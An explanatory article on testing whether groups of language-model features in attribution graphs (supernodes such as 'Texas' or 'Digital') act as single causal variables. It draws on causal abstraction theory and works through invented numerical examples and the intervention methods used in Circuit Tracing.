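# Testing whether a group of features acts as one causal variable

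## Features, groups of features, and how researchers intervene on them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's outputs by describing the computations inside it. In language models, researchers often split the internal activity into features, small units that usually carry a human label such as "the word digital", and then trace how the features active on a prompt lead to the next word. A single prompt can involve hundreds of features, many of them close in meaning, so researchers merge similar features into a group, name the group ("Texas", "say a sport"), and treat it as a single cause of the model's answer. The claim that the group acts as a single cause is empirical, and researchers can test it by switching the group off, replacing it with another group, or changing its members one at a time, and checking whether the model responds as it would to a change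 in one variable.

### From neurons to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, it carries a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to this vector through attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

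A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes individual neurons difficult units to study. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In the simplest model of superposition, the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and each weight is the value of that feature on the current input. A space with *m* dimensions can hold at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so when there are more features than that, some directions overlap, and a measurement along one of them is also affected by the others. This interference is small as long as only a few features are present at once.

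Sparse dictionaries exploit this sparsity to recover the features. In the notation of Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, lightly simplified, a dictionary takes an activation vector *h* and computes

z = f(Eh + b), and then ĥ = Dz + c.

Training sets the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c, pushing ĥ towards a target vector while keeping most entries of z at zero. The function f sets negative values to zero. The vector z has many more entries than *h*, often 32 times as many or more. Each entry of z is a feature, its value on an input is the feature's activation, and the matching column of D is the direction the feature writes into the model. To label a feature, a researcher reads the texts on which its activation is highest and looks at the output tokens it promotes or suppresses.

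Dictionaries differ in what they reconstruct. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the same activations that it reads. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it stands in for the MLP's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper behind much of the work on feature groups, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the research model's MLPs with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of their test prompts. Because the features only approximate the model, any hypothesis based on them needs checking in the original model.

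### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how one prompt leads to one output. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each position, the candidate output tokens, and "error nodes", which hold whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. An edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the linear connection between the direction that *s* writes and the direction that *t* reads. The connection is linear only because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. With those fixed, the edges arriving at a feature add up exactly to its input, before the threshold that decides whether it fires. The price is that the graph shows which information moved between positions but not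 why the attention heads moved it.

Each feature node is a feature at a particular token position. Hanna and colleagues published a graph for the small open model Gemma-2 (2B) on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their "Texas" group has six nodes, in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20, all at the token "Dallas". The layer-20 feature is also active one token later, at "is", but they did not include that node in the group.

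Full graphs can have millions of edges even on short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The diagrams they present therefore group nodes into supernodes, each drawn as a single box.

### Why one concept turns up as several features

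Pruning leaves more nodes to merge because a concept does not always have exactly one feature. The main reason is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary spreads over two or more narrower features in a larger one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for question marks, periods and commas. The general concept, which the model may well use, then has no feature of its own. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in output features. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, and the features appeared to get narrower as the transcoder got larger, so they grouped the related features by hand.

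Researchers can measure feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from a limited number of SAE features. For the letter L, accuracy jumped when the classifier could use two features instead of one, which indicates a split. For N, the second feature barely improved accuracy.

It is less clear whether the narrow features produced by splitting correspond to distinctions the model makes or are a by-product of how dictionaries are scored in training. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives evidence that they can be a by-product. In a task where a model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names, SAEs spread a single two-valued attribute over ten or more features, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no clear meaning. The paper then reproduced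 the effect on artificial data drawn from just two clusters, with no finer structure to find. As Shi and colleagues describe the result, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 features achieved a better combined score for reconstruction and sparsity than the best dictionary with two, even in the limit of infinite data.

If splitting is an artefact, merging the pieces may recover a variable that the model uses, but if the pieces have different causal roles, merging them hides that difference. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the features in the two-name task have distinct causal roles, so the split in that task remains unexplained.

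A related fault, feature absorption, affects which features belong in a group. A general feature fails to activate on some inputs where its concept is present, because a more specific feature represents the concept there instead. Shi and colleagues describe a case in Gemma-2-2B in which a feature for words beginning with S was inactive on "short", while a feature for the word "short" was active. Setting that second feature to zero lowered the logit of the correct letter, relative to the average incorrect letter, by more than 6. No other feature had an effect as large as 0.5. A researcher who built a "begins with S" group from labels alone could easily leave out the "short" feature, which had by far the largest effect on this input.

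Repetition across layers also produces near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this path into features at layer 1. This merging happens within the dictionary, before researchers group any features.

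### How researchers choose the groups

*Circuit Tracing* gives a worked example of grouping features by hand. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. For this acronym, only the initial D matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merged them into one "Digital" supernode. The justification depends on the prompt, and the same three features might not belong together on a question about capitalisation.

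Their criteria for grouping features depend on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar incoming or outgoing edges. They generally want the members to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. They also admit some features with mixed meanings, such as one in their "Michael Jordan" group that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player.

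Ameisen and colleagues call their grouping process "inherently somewhat subjective" and acknowledge that it probably loses information. They tried clustering the features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They say they did not try to measure how coherent the groups are, and they left readers to judge whether the groupings make sense.

Drawing edges between supernodes also involves assuming that their members' effects add up. Ameisen and colleagues calculate each edge by summing the edges from all members of the source group, then taking a weighted average over the members of the target group. The sum makes sense within the graph, where direct effects are linear, but the members' effects may not add up in the original model when a researcher changes them.

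Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours, and several teams have since automated it using different kinds of evidence. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort features into groups based on short descriptions of them. Their method ignores each feature's layer and position and the flow of attribution between features. They then tested whether another model, given a group's description, could pick out the group's one member from ten features. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for groups made from the 50 most influential features, against 66.6% for human-made groups. This is good evidence that a group's members share a meaning, but not that they share an effect, since two features about Texas could push the answer in opposite directions.

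Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, clustered raw MLP neurons instead of dictionary features, grouping them directly by which input tokens drove each neuron and which outputs it promoted or suppressed. They noted that, because earlier grouping was manual, it was unclear in advance "what properties a good supernode has". They chose their own, including that a group should not mix neurons with opposing effects on the output. On questions about state capitals, standard clustering methods produced groups in which 10% to 23% of the pairs had entirely opposing output effects, compared with 0.1% or less for their own method.

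### Ablation, steering and joint intervention

Researchers test the hypotheses an attribution graph suggests by changing features in the model itself. They compute a feature's activation on the prompt, alter it, put the altered contribution back into the model, and observe how later features and the output change. Ablation removes the contribution, usually by setting the activation to zero. Steering multiplies the contribution by a chosen factor, which may be above one or negative. A joint intervention changes all members of a group at once, while a single-member intervention changes only one.

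Suppose three "Digital" features A, B and C contribute 2, 2 and 1 to the input of a later feature, "say a word starting with D", which has no other input. The later feature's activation equals its input when that input exceeds 3.5 and is zero otherwise. The numbers are invented, but many real dictionaries use a threshold of this kind.

| Intervention | Input to the later feature | Its activation |
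|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
| Ablate A | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Ablate B | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Ablate C | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 4 |
| Steer A by a factor of 2 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 7 |
| Ablate A, B and C jointly | 0 | 0 |
| Steer A, B and C jointly by −1 | −2 − 2 − 1 = −5 | 0 |

Whether the members look additive depends on where the researcher measures. At the input, the effects of the single ablations (2, 2 and 1) add up to the effect of the joint ablation, 5. But the single ablations lower the activation by 5, 5 and 1, a total of 11, while the joint ablation lowers it by only 5.

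Researchers also have to choose which layers to change, because a cross-layer feature writes to many of them. In constrained patching, the main method in *Circuit Tracing*, the researcher computes the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and holds them fixed, so only later layers can react. In iterative patching, the researcher also recomputes the features inside the range, which captures more of the intervention's effects but lets errors build up.

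Researchers also choose how much to change the features. Ameisen and colleagues often had to steer by negative factors to shift the model's predictions meaningfully, and they suspect this is because their interventions only partly capture the underlying mechanisms. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activations of the features in their Texas group by −4. Feature activations are never negative when the model runs normally, so such an experiment puts the group into a state that no prompt would produce.

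Joint interventions are the natural way to test a supernode because they treat it as a single unit, as the diagram does. But a researcher can multiply any set of features by −1, and the output may well change even if those features don't belong together. A change in output is therefore not enough to show that a supernode acts as one causal variable.

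## What a group must satisfy to count as one causal variable

A group of features acts as one causal variable when its value contains everything about its members needed to predict what happens downstream. Suppose the members' activations are summarized by a single value, such as a weighted sum. If the group is one variable, any two settings of the members that give the same value must have the same effects on later features and outputs. If the effects differ, "set the group to 2" could mean several different interventions, and a diagram with one box for the group doesn't specify which one.

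In symbols, let x be the list of the members' activations and s the summary function. Let y(x) be the downstream values when a researcher holds the members at x and leaves the prompt and the rest of the model alone. The condition is:

if s(x) = s(x′), then y(x) = y(x′), for all settings x and x′ under consideration.

To count as one causal variable, a group must satisfy y(x) = h(s(x)) for some function h, where x is a setting of the group's members, s is the summary function, and y(x) is the resulting downstream values. The members then affect the rest of the model only through s. Whether a group meets this condition depends on which summary function the researcher uses, which downstream values count, and which settings the researcher considers. The condition comes from the theory of causal inference, where it grew out of problems with variables such as blood cholesterol.

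### Total cholesterol and ambiguous manipulation

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) starts from a hypothetical study that identifies total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In the paper's simplified model, LDL and HDL are each either low or high, and the total is "medium" when exactly one is high. The paper gives two versions of this model, with invented probabilities of heart disease.

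| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Heart disease, version 1 | Heart disease, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In version 1, setting total cholesterol to medium gives a probability of 0.8 or 0.1, depending on which kind is high. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, because the total does not determine the values of the variables that cause the outcome. A randomised trial would produce a single figure that depended on how the drug or diet happened to change the two kinds, but the results would not reveal this dependence. They think it is better to report the whole range of possible effects, put probabilities on the underlying settings, or say that the effect is unknown.

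The confusion also occurred in practice. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, recount that some diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease, while others found the opposite. Similarly, an experiment that steers a feature group in only one way shows the effect of one setting of the members, but another setting with the same group value might have a different effect.

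In version 2, both ways of reaching a medium total give a probability of 0.3, so the effect on heart disease is determinate. But HDL also causes a second illness in the model, with probability 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high, so the effect of a medium total on that illness is still ambiguous. A group of features may likewise act as one variable for the model's final answer but as several variables for the features between the group and that answer.

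The structure of the causal graph does not require the two values in version 2 to match at 0.3. Spirtes and Scheines point out that such matches are excluded by faithfulness, a standard assumption in causal discovery that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph rather than from an exact balance of numbers. They had to relax this assumption to allow for determinate totals. A researcher who defines a group value therefore has no general reason to expect it to meet the condition. Training may have produced features with matching effects, but the researcher would have to check this.

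### Causal classes

Spirtes and Scheines start with a summary variable and ask whether its effects are determinate. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, instead build the variable from the effects. They put two detailed states of a system in the same causal class if each outcome has the same probability whichever of the two states the system is set to. Each class is one value of the causal variable, so the variable's effects are determinate by construction.

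They demonstrated this in a simulated experiment with images and 100 neurons. A horizontal bar in the image made half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The position of the bars and the noise in the pixels made no difference. The images therefore fall into four causal classes: no bar, only a horizontal bar, only a vertical bar, and both. Their algorithm recovered these four classes from 10,000 images and the simulated responses.

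The algorithm clusters images by their estimated effects rather than by appearance. It clusters the neural recordings by how likely each one is after each image. Clustering the recordings by appearance would have split each true class in two, because the other half of the neurons sometimes fell into a strong rhythm unrelated to the image. Grouping features by their text descriptions, as Patel and colleagues did, is closer to clustering by appearance, so it can merge features with different effects or separate features with the same effects.

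Chalupka and colleagues also define coarser variables for researchers who care about only some of the outcomes. "Contains a horizontal bar" is a valid cause of the pulse, because the probability of a pulse is 0.8 whatever else the image contains. "Contains a vertical bar" is not a valid cause, because the probability among images with a vertical bar is 0.8 if there is also a horizontal bar and 0 if there isn't, which makes the manipulation ambiguous. They also require different values of a variable to have different effects, so that it makes no needless distinctions.

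A system may not have useful variables of this kind. Chalupka and colleagues note that the causal classes may be barely coarser than the detailed states, and that almost all possible systems have no valid coarser variables beyond those classes. They conclude that simple, separate causes such as the two bars strongly indicate separate mechanisms. By the same reasoning, a feature group that passed a demanding test would be informative, because few arbitrary groups would pass.

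An intervention on one variable should also leave the others alone. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), which *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* builds on, gives the example of an image where one variable is the average brightness and another is the presence of certain shapes. Both depend on the same pixels, so a researcher changing the brightness has to preserve the shapes. Features with mixed meanings pose the same problem in language models. Steering the "Michael Jordan" group, for example, also changes whatever else the model uses the group's "synergy" feature for.

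### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues extended the idea from single variables to whole models. They compare a detailed causal model with a simpler one using two maps. One map, τ, turns each detailed state into a state of the simpler model, as a summary function does. The other, ω, pairs each intervention on the detailed model with an intervention on the simpler one. The simpler model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if two procedures always give the same result:

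1. Intervene on the detailed model, let it run, and summarise the outcome with τ.
2. Translate the intervention with ω, carry it out in the simpler model, and let that run.

The results must match for every intervention on a stated list. Every intervention on the simpler model must have a counterpart in the detailed model, and the translation ω must preserve order, meaning that if a researcher can add a second intervention on top of a first in the detailed model, the same must hold for their translations. This is one precise version of causal abstraction. It implies the condition for a single group, because two settings of the members that translate into the same group value must lead to the same summarised outcome.

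Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages can meet this standard. Take *n* causes W and *m* effects Z, where

Z(i) = A(i,1)W(1) + … + A(i,n)W(n) + noise.

Suppose that for each cause, the weights on all the effects add up to the same number *a*. Adding up the equations for all the effects gives *a* times the sum of the causes, plus noise. Dividing by *m*, and writing the sum of the causes as *n* times their mean, gives

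mean of Z = (an/m) × mean of W + mean noise.

The mean of the causes is therefore enough to predict the mean of the effects. (Rubenstein and colleagues print the coefficient as a/m, but an/m is correct.)

The theorem requires only that each cause has the same total effect, so the causes may act on different targets. With two causes and two effects, W(1) could raise only Z(1) and W(2) only Z(2), each by one unit. The mean of W would still predict the mean of Z perfectly, although setting W to (1,0) or (0,1) produces different effects. Edges in attribution graphs often connect two groups, and a source group may act as one variable on the target group's average while its members activate different members of the target. The grouping then fails if the target's members have different downstream effects.

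Whether a group counts as one causal variable also depends on which interventions are allowed. In the averaging theorem, a researcher may set all the causes together, all the effects together, or both, but may not set just one cause. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their transformations would no longer be exact if more interventions were allowed.

### Constructive abstraction and the allowed interventions

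Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformations are too easy to achieve. They construct two unrelated models that are exact transformations of each other by giving all the probability to one background situation and allowing no interventions except doing nothing, which leaves so little to match that almost any model will fit. Testing a feature group on one prompt with one joint ablation comes close to this extreme, because many incompatible accounts of the group would predict the same result.

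Another weakness is that the researcher can choose ω freely, and a convenient choice can hide differences between the models. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. An intervention on the detailed model counts as setting a group to a value only if it leaves the group with exactly that value and leaves the other summary variables free. They also require the match to hold in every background situation, so that no choice of probabilities can hide a failure.

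Beckers and Halpern's most demanding definition, constructive abstraction, comes closest to what researchers do when they draw supernodes. It divides the detailed variables into separate groups, gives each group its own summary function, and drops any variables left over. Every possible intervention on the summary variables must have a counterpart in the detailed model, and the outcomes must match. They say that clustering makes sense only if the clustered variables "work the same way" under the allowed interventions, and they warn against replacing X, Y and Z with the sum X + Y + Z when different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

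One of their examples has 99 voters in three groups of 33, two advertisements that may influence them, and a simpler model that records the number of votes in favour in each group. Setting all 33 votes in a group fixes that group's total. If an intervention only makes voter 3 vote in favour, the total still depends on the other 32 voters in the group, so the intervention has no clear counterpart in the simpler model.

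Ablating one member of a feature group, for example by setting A to zero, does not specify a value for the group. If the researcher also records or fixes the activations of the other members, the result shows the effect of one complete setting, such as (0,1,1). That result can provide evidence about the group only when it is compared with results from other settings that have the same group value.

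### A worked example with three members

This example, with invented numbers, shows how common tests can miss a failure of the condition. A group has three members with activations a, b and c. Two later features, D and E, each take a weighted sum of these activations as input. D uses weights 2, 1 and 1. E uses weights 4, 2 and 2 in the first case, and 1, 3 and 3 in the second.

| Setting (a, b, c) | D, both cases | E, first case | E, second case |
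|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

In the first case, the settings (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) both give D = 2 and E = 4. The single number 2a + b + c predicts both readers, since D equals that number and E is twice as large. In the second case, both settings still give D = 2, but E is 1 for one and 6 for the other, so knowing only that the group has the value 2 is not enough to predict E.

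Three common checks give the same verdict in both cases:

- Ablating the whole group lowers both D and E to zero.
- The effects are additive. Starting from (1,1,1), the single ablations lower E by 4, 2 and 2 in the first case and by 1, 3 and 3 in the second, which add up to the joint effects of 8 and 7.
- All the weights are positive, so the members agree in sign.

Steering all three members by a common factor also fails to distinguish the two cases. Starting from (1,1,1), a factor of k gives D = 4k in both cases, with E = 8k in the first and 7k in the second. Each result looks like the response to a single variable. The difference appears only when the researcher changes the members relative to one another, for example by lowering *a* and raising *b* and *c* so that D stays the same.

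Both groups would look the same in an attribution graph, because it sums the members' edges. At (1,1,1) the second group would have edges of 4 to D and 7 to E, and those totals would not show that *a* contributes mostly to D while *b* and *c* contribute mostly to E.

### Proportional effect profiles

The two cases differ in their members' effect profiles. A member's effect profile lists the change that one unit of that member causes in each reader. In the first case the profiles are (2,4), (1,2) and (1,2), which are all multiples of (1,2). In the second they are (2,1), (1,3) and (1,3), and the profile of *a* is not a multiple of the others. When the readers are linear, one number is enough exactly when the profiles are proportional.

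One direction is easy to see. If every profile is a multiple of a common profile v, so that member j has the profile c(j)v, then the combined effect of any setting is

(c(1)x(1) + … + c(n)x(n)) × v,

and the weighted sum in brackets fixes it. For the other direction, suppose that some weighted sum with weights c(j) is enough. Raise member j by 1/c(j) and lower member k by 1/c(k). The sum does not change, so no reader may change either. The profile of j divided by c(j) must therefore equal the profile of k divided by c(k), which makes the two proportional. A member with weight zero in the sum must have no effect at all. The argument covers weighted sums, and the result extends to any continuous summary function. Without continuity, someone could interleave the digits of two numbers and call the result one value.

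Several practical points follow from this criterion:

- The summary function has to use the right weights. Even in the first case the plain sum a + b + c fails, because (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) both have the sum 1 but give D = 2 and D = 1.
- Agreement of sign is not necessary. Members with the profiles (2,4) and (−1,−2) push in opposite directions, yet the single number 2a − b predicts both readers.
- A single linear reader cannot reveal a failure. With only D to measure, every profile is one number, and single numbers are always proportional. If a researcher measures only one logit and the effects on it are linear, any collection of features will pass.

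The last point is a reason to measure intermediate features as well as the answer, as experiments that compare members' measured effect profiles do.

The choice of readers is especially important for groups that span many layers. In the "Texas" group, the layer-4 member can influence features in layers 5 to 19, but the layer-20 member cannot, because it comes later. If the layer-4 member does influence any of them, the two profiles cannot be proportional over all features after layer 4. They may still be proportional over features after layer 20, so the group could be one variable for the last part of the computation but not for the middle.

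### Redundant members

Additivity was not enough in the second case above, and it is not necessary either. Suppose a reader computes min(1, a + b + c), which equals the sum of the members until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At (1,1,1), the output is 1. Ablating any one member leaves a sum of 2, and ablating any two leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays at 1 in both cases. Only ablating all three lowers it to 0.

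The single effects add up to 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the group is far from additive. Yet the output depends only on a + b + c, so any two settings with the same sum have the same effect. Other components that read the sum could respond to it in different nonlinear ways, and the group would still meet the condition. A researcher who took the lack of additivity or of single effects as proof that the features don't belong together would reject a valid variable.

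Measuring additivity therefore shows whether members' effects combine without saturation, thresholds or other interactions, not whether the group acts as a single variable. The "Digital" features in the earlier threshold example are also non-additive at the output, but they act through a single sum.

The proportional-profiles criterion is still useful when readers are nonlinear. If smooth readers depend on the members only through a smooth summary function, then at any setting, small changes in the members must have proportional effects across the readers. Those effects can vary in size between settings and can fall to zero near saturation, as they do here at (1,1,1), so comparing profiles there would provide no information.

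### Group values with several dimensions

If one number can't summarize a group, two may be enough. In the second case of the worked example, *a* and *b* + *c* together predict both D and E. Because *b* and *c* have identical profiles, they could form a separate group without *a*. A researcher could also keep all three in one group and give it a value with two parts. For linear readers, the value needs as many parts as there are linearly independent profiles among the members, which is the rank of the matrix whose columns are the profiles.

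Some causal researchers treat groups this way from the start. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) defines a cluster as a vector of all its detailed variables, and an intervention on the cluster as setting all of them at once. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) shows how reducing a group to a single summary can hide a causal link. Its example reduces each of two groups to its first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation. If the main causal link runs between the second components, the analysis misses it. The pattern that varies most within a feature group may likewise differ from the pattern that affects later features.

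But allowing more dimensions makes the condition easier to meet. If the value of a group lists every member's activation, no two different settings share a value, so the condition holds automatically. That may be a reasonable way to describe a group, but it doesn't support a diagram in which "Texas" is a single quantity that goes up or down. The claim that a group acts as one variable is informative to the extent that the group's value is simpler than the list of its members' activations.

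### Members that rise and fall together

The three-member example also shows how a group can look like one variable on ordinary text but fail under intervention. Suppose a, b and c always have the same activation t on ordinary text. In the second case, D is then always 4t and E is always 7t, so t predicts both perfectly, however many ordinary prompts the researcher tries.

Ablating *a* from the setting (1,1,1) lowers D to 2. If the group were one variable, D = 2 would mean t = 0.5, and E should be 3.5, but E is 6. The prediction fails because the ablation breaks a pattern that every natural input had followed, revealing the different weights on D and E.

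*Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives a similar example about the weather. "Today's temperature" may mean the air temperature right around a sensor or the average over a whole region. The two largely agree when people only observe them. Heating the air around the sensor would make the two differ and would have a negligible effect on tomorrow's weather, while changing the regional average would have a large effect.

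Features in a real group need not vary together like this. In the two-name task described earlier, the features that shared one attribute fired on mostly separate sets of prompts, so natural inputs resemble (t,0,0) and (0,t,0) more than (t,t,t). Different prompts produce different settings of the group, so a researcher can compare settings with the same group value without creating artificial ones. How much a researcher can learn from natural text depends on how much the balance between members varies.

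### Can realistic groups meet the condition?

Janzing and Garrido Mejia doubt that many variables in everyday causal talk meet any such condition, even a weak one. The effect of changing a large-scale quantity usually depends on how someone changes it. For example, using a strict speed limit to reduce traffic on a road may send drivers to other roads, while reducing it by improving public transport would not.

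They use a small model to argue that the causal direction between two averages depends on which actions are available as well as on the system. In the model, X(1) causes Y(1), Y(2) causes X(2), and the macro-variables are the average of the two X's and the average of the two Y's. Someone who raises the X average through X(1) sees the Y average rise and concludes that X causes Y. Someone who raises the Y average through Y(2) sees the X average rise and concludes the opposite.

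When two feature groups are interleaved across layers, the direction of causation between them can depend on which members the researcher changes. Within a single forward pass, a feature cannot affect features in earlier layers. But if both groups have members in early and late layers, an early member of each may influence a late member of the other.

One reply to this doubt is to require only approximate agreement. Rubenstein and colleagues suggested softening their definition because a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be better than an accurate but complicated one. Beckers and Halpern also planned an approximate version, since most mappings between levels are only roughly correct in practice. In the worked example, E might have the weights 4.1, 2 and 1.9. The settings (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) would give E values of 4.1 and 3.9. The group fails the strict condition, but the gap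 of 0.2 is small compared with the effect, and many researchers would accept it.

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, turn the trade-off into an optimisation problem. They look for the summary T of the detailed variables X that minimises

I(X;T) − β × I_c(Y | do(T)).

The first term measures how much information the summary keeps about the detailed variables. The second measures how much intervening on the summary reduces uncertainty about an outcome Y. β sets the weight of causal control relative to simplicity, so a larger β favours a more detailed summary with more control over the outcome.

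Simoes and colleagues calculate the effect of setting T to a value by averaging over the detailed settings compatible with that value, in practice with equal prior weight on all settings. This gives every summary a definite effect, but the average can hide the ambiguity that Spirtes and Scheines described. In version 1 of their cholesterol model, a medium total would have an average risk of (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45, which is wrong for both ways of reaching it. An approximate claim about a feature group should therefore include the spread of effects among settings that share a value, as well as the average.

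The other reply is to restrict the interventions. A researcher can claim that a group is one variable only for certain settings, such as those that occur on natural inputs, or only when all members change by the same factor. The second group in the worked example qualifies under either restriction, provided its members always change together. This narrower claim may be enough to explain ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't cover experiments that ablate one member.

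*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) warns against taking this restriction too far. At the extreme, "setting" an aggregate to a value would mean waiting until its parts happened to produce that value. This would only sample data, so it risks mistaking a shared cause for a causal effect. The paper adds that people often want causal estimates in order to predict what happens outside the usual distribution. Language-model researchers can take a middle course by using an interchange intervention, which copies the members' natural activations from one prompt into another. This intervenes on the members while keeping them in a combination that the model produces by itself. If the group passes, the result supports using it as one variable for combinations like those. Steering its members by a negative factor puts them outside that range.

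## Suppressing a whole group in attribution-graph case studies

Ameisen and colleagues usually test a supernode by reversing the sign of all its members' activations at once and checking whether the later supernodes and the model's answer change as the attribution graph predicts. No prompt would produce these negative activations.

### How the intervention works

Cross-layer features complicate this test. A feature in layer 1 may write to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the layer-2 output may have helped to produce the layer-3 output. If a researcher adds the change at layer 2, lets layer 3 react, and then adds the change at layer 3 as well, part of the effect counts twice. Constrained patching avoids this by fixing the MLP outputs in advance. For one supernode, the procedure is:

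1. Run the model on the prompt and record its feature activations, MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Multiply every member's activation by −1, so that a member at 3 goes to −3.
3. For each layer in a chosen range, calculate the MLP output with the members at their new values, and hold it there.
4. Run the model onwards from the last layer in the range, keeping the attention patterns at their recorded values. The MLPs after the range can respond.
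5. Add up the activations of the members of each later supernode, and divide by the original total. Record the change in the output as well.
6. Repeat with different end layers, and keep the range that suppresses the answer's logit the most.

Fixing the MLP outputs also blocks some real effects. If the range runs from layer 1 to layer 5, features in layer 3 may change, but the change can't pass through the MLPs of layers 4 and 5. The end layer determines which parts of the mechanism can respond. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features influence the answer mainly through groups in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing an "Analytics" feature to level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because the intermediate groups can't respond once the range includes them.

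Fixing the attention patterns also excludes any effect that features have by changing those patterns. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has little influence on the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where attention heads attend. Suppressing the "National" features with this procedure would miss that effect.

### Why the factor is negative

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions reach only part of the mechanism, so they steer negatively to compensate. In their appendix on steering factors, they call their choice of factor "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". When they add a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they likewise often use an activation well above its typical level.

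One reason for the shortfall is that constrained patching leaves the features' contributions after the end layer unchanged. Another may be the transcoders' reconstruction error, because the intervention leaves this unexplained part of the activity at its original value. The error was about 11.5% for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers may also have left relevant features out of the group.

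A simple model shows how a negative factor compensates, and what it hides. Suppose the group supplies a share *p* of a later feature's input, and parts of the same mechanism that the intervention doesn't reach supply the rest. Steering the group by a factor M leaves

pM + (1 − p)

of the original input. If p is 0.5, ablation (M = 0) leaves half of the input, and a factor of −1 leaves none. If p is 1, ablation is enough to remove the input, and a factor of −1 reverses it. Because feature activations can't fall below zero, the later feature switches off under a factor of −1 in both cases. The result doesn't show whether the group was the whole cause or half of it. Measuring the input at several factors would help, because in this model the input changes by p for each unit of M.

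### The acronym

For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the attribution graph has a separate path for each word that contributes a letter to "DAG". "Digital" features promote a group labelled "say D_", "Analytics" features promote "say _A", and both paths lead to "say DA_" and "say DAG". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for one word, the group for that word's letter weakened. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features also weakened "say DA_", as the graph predicts.

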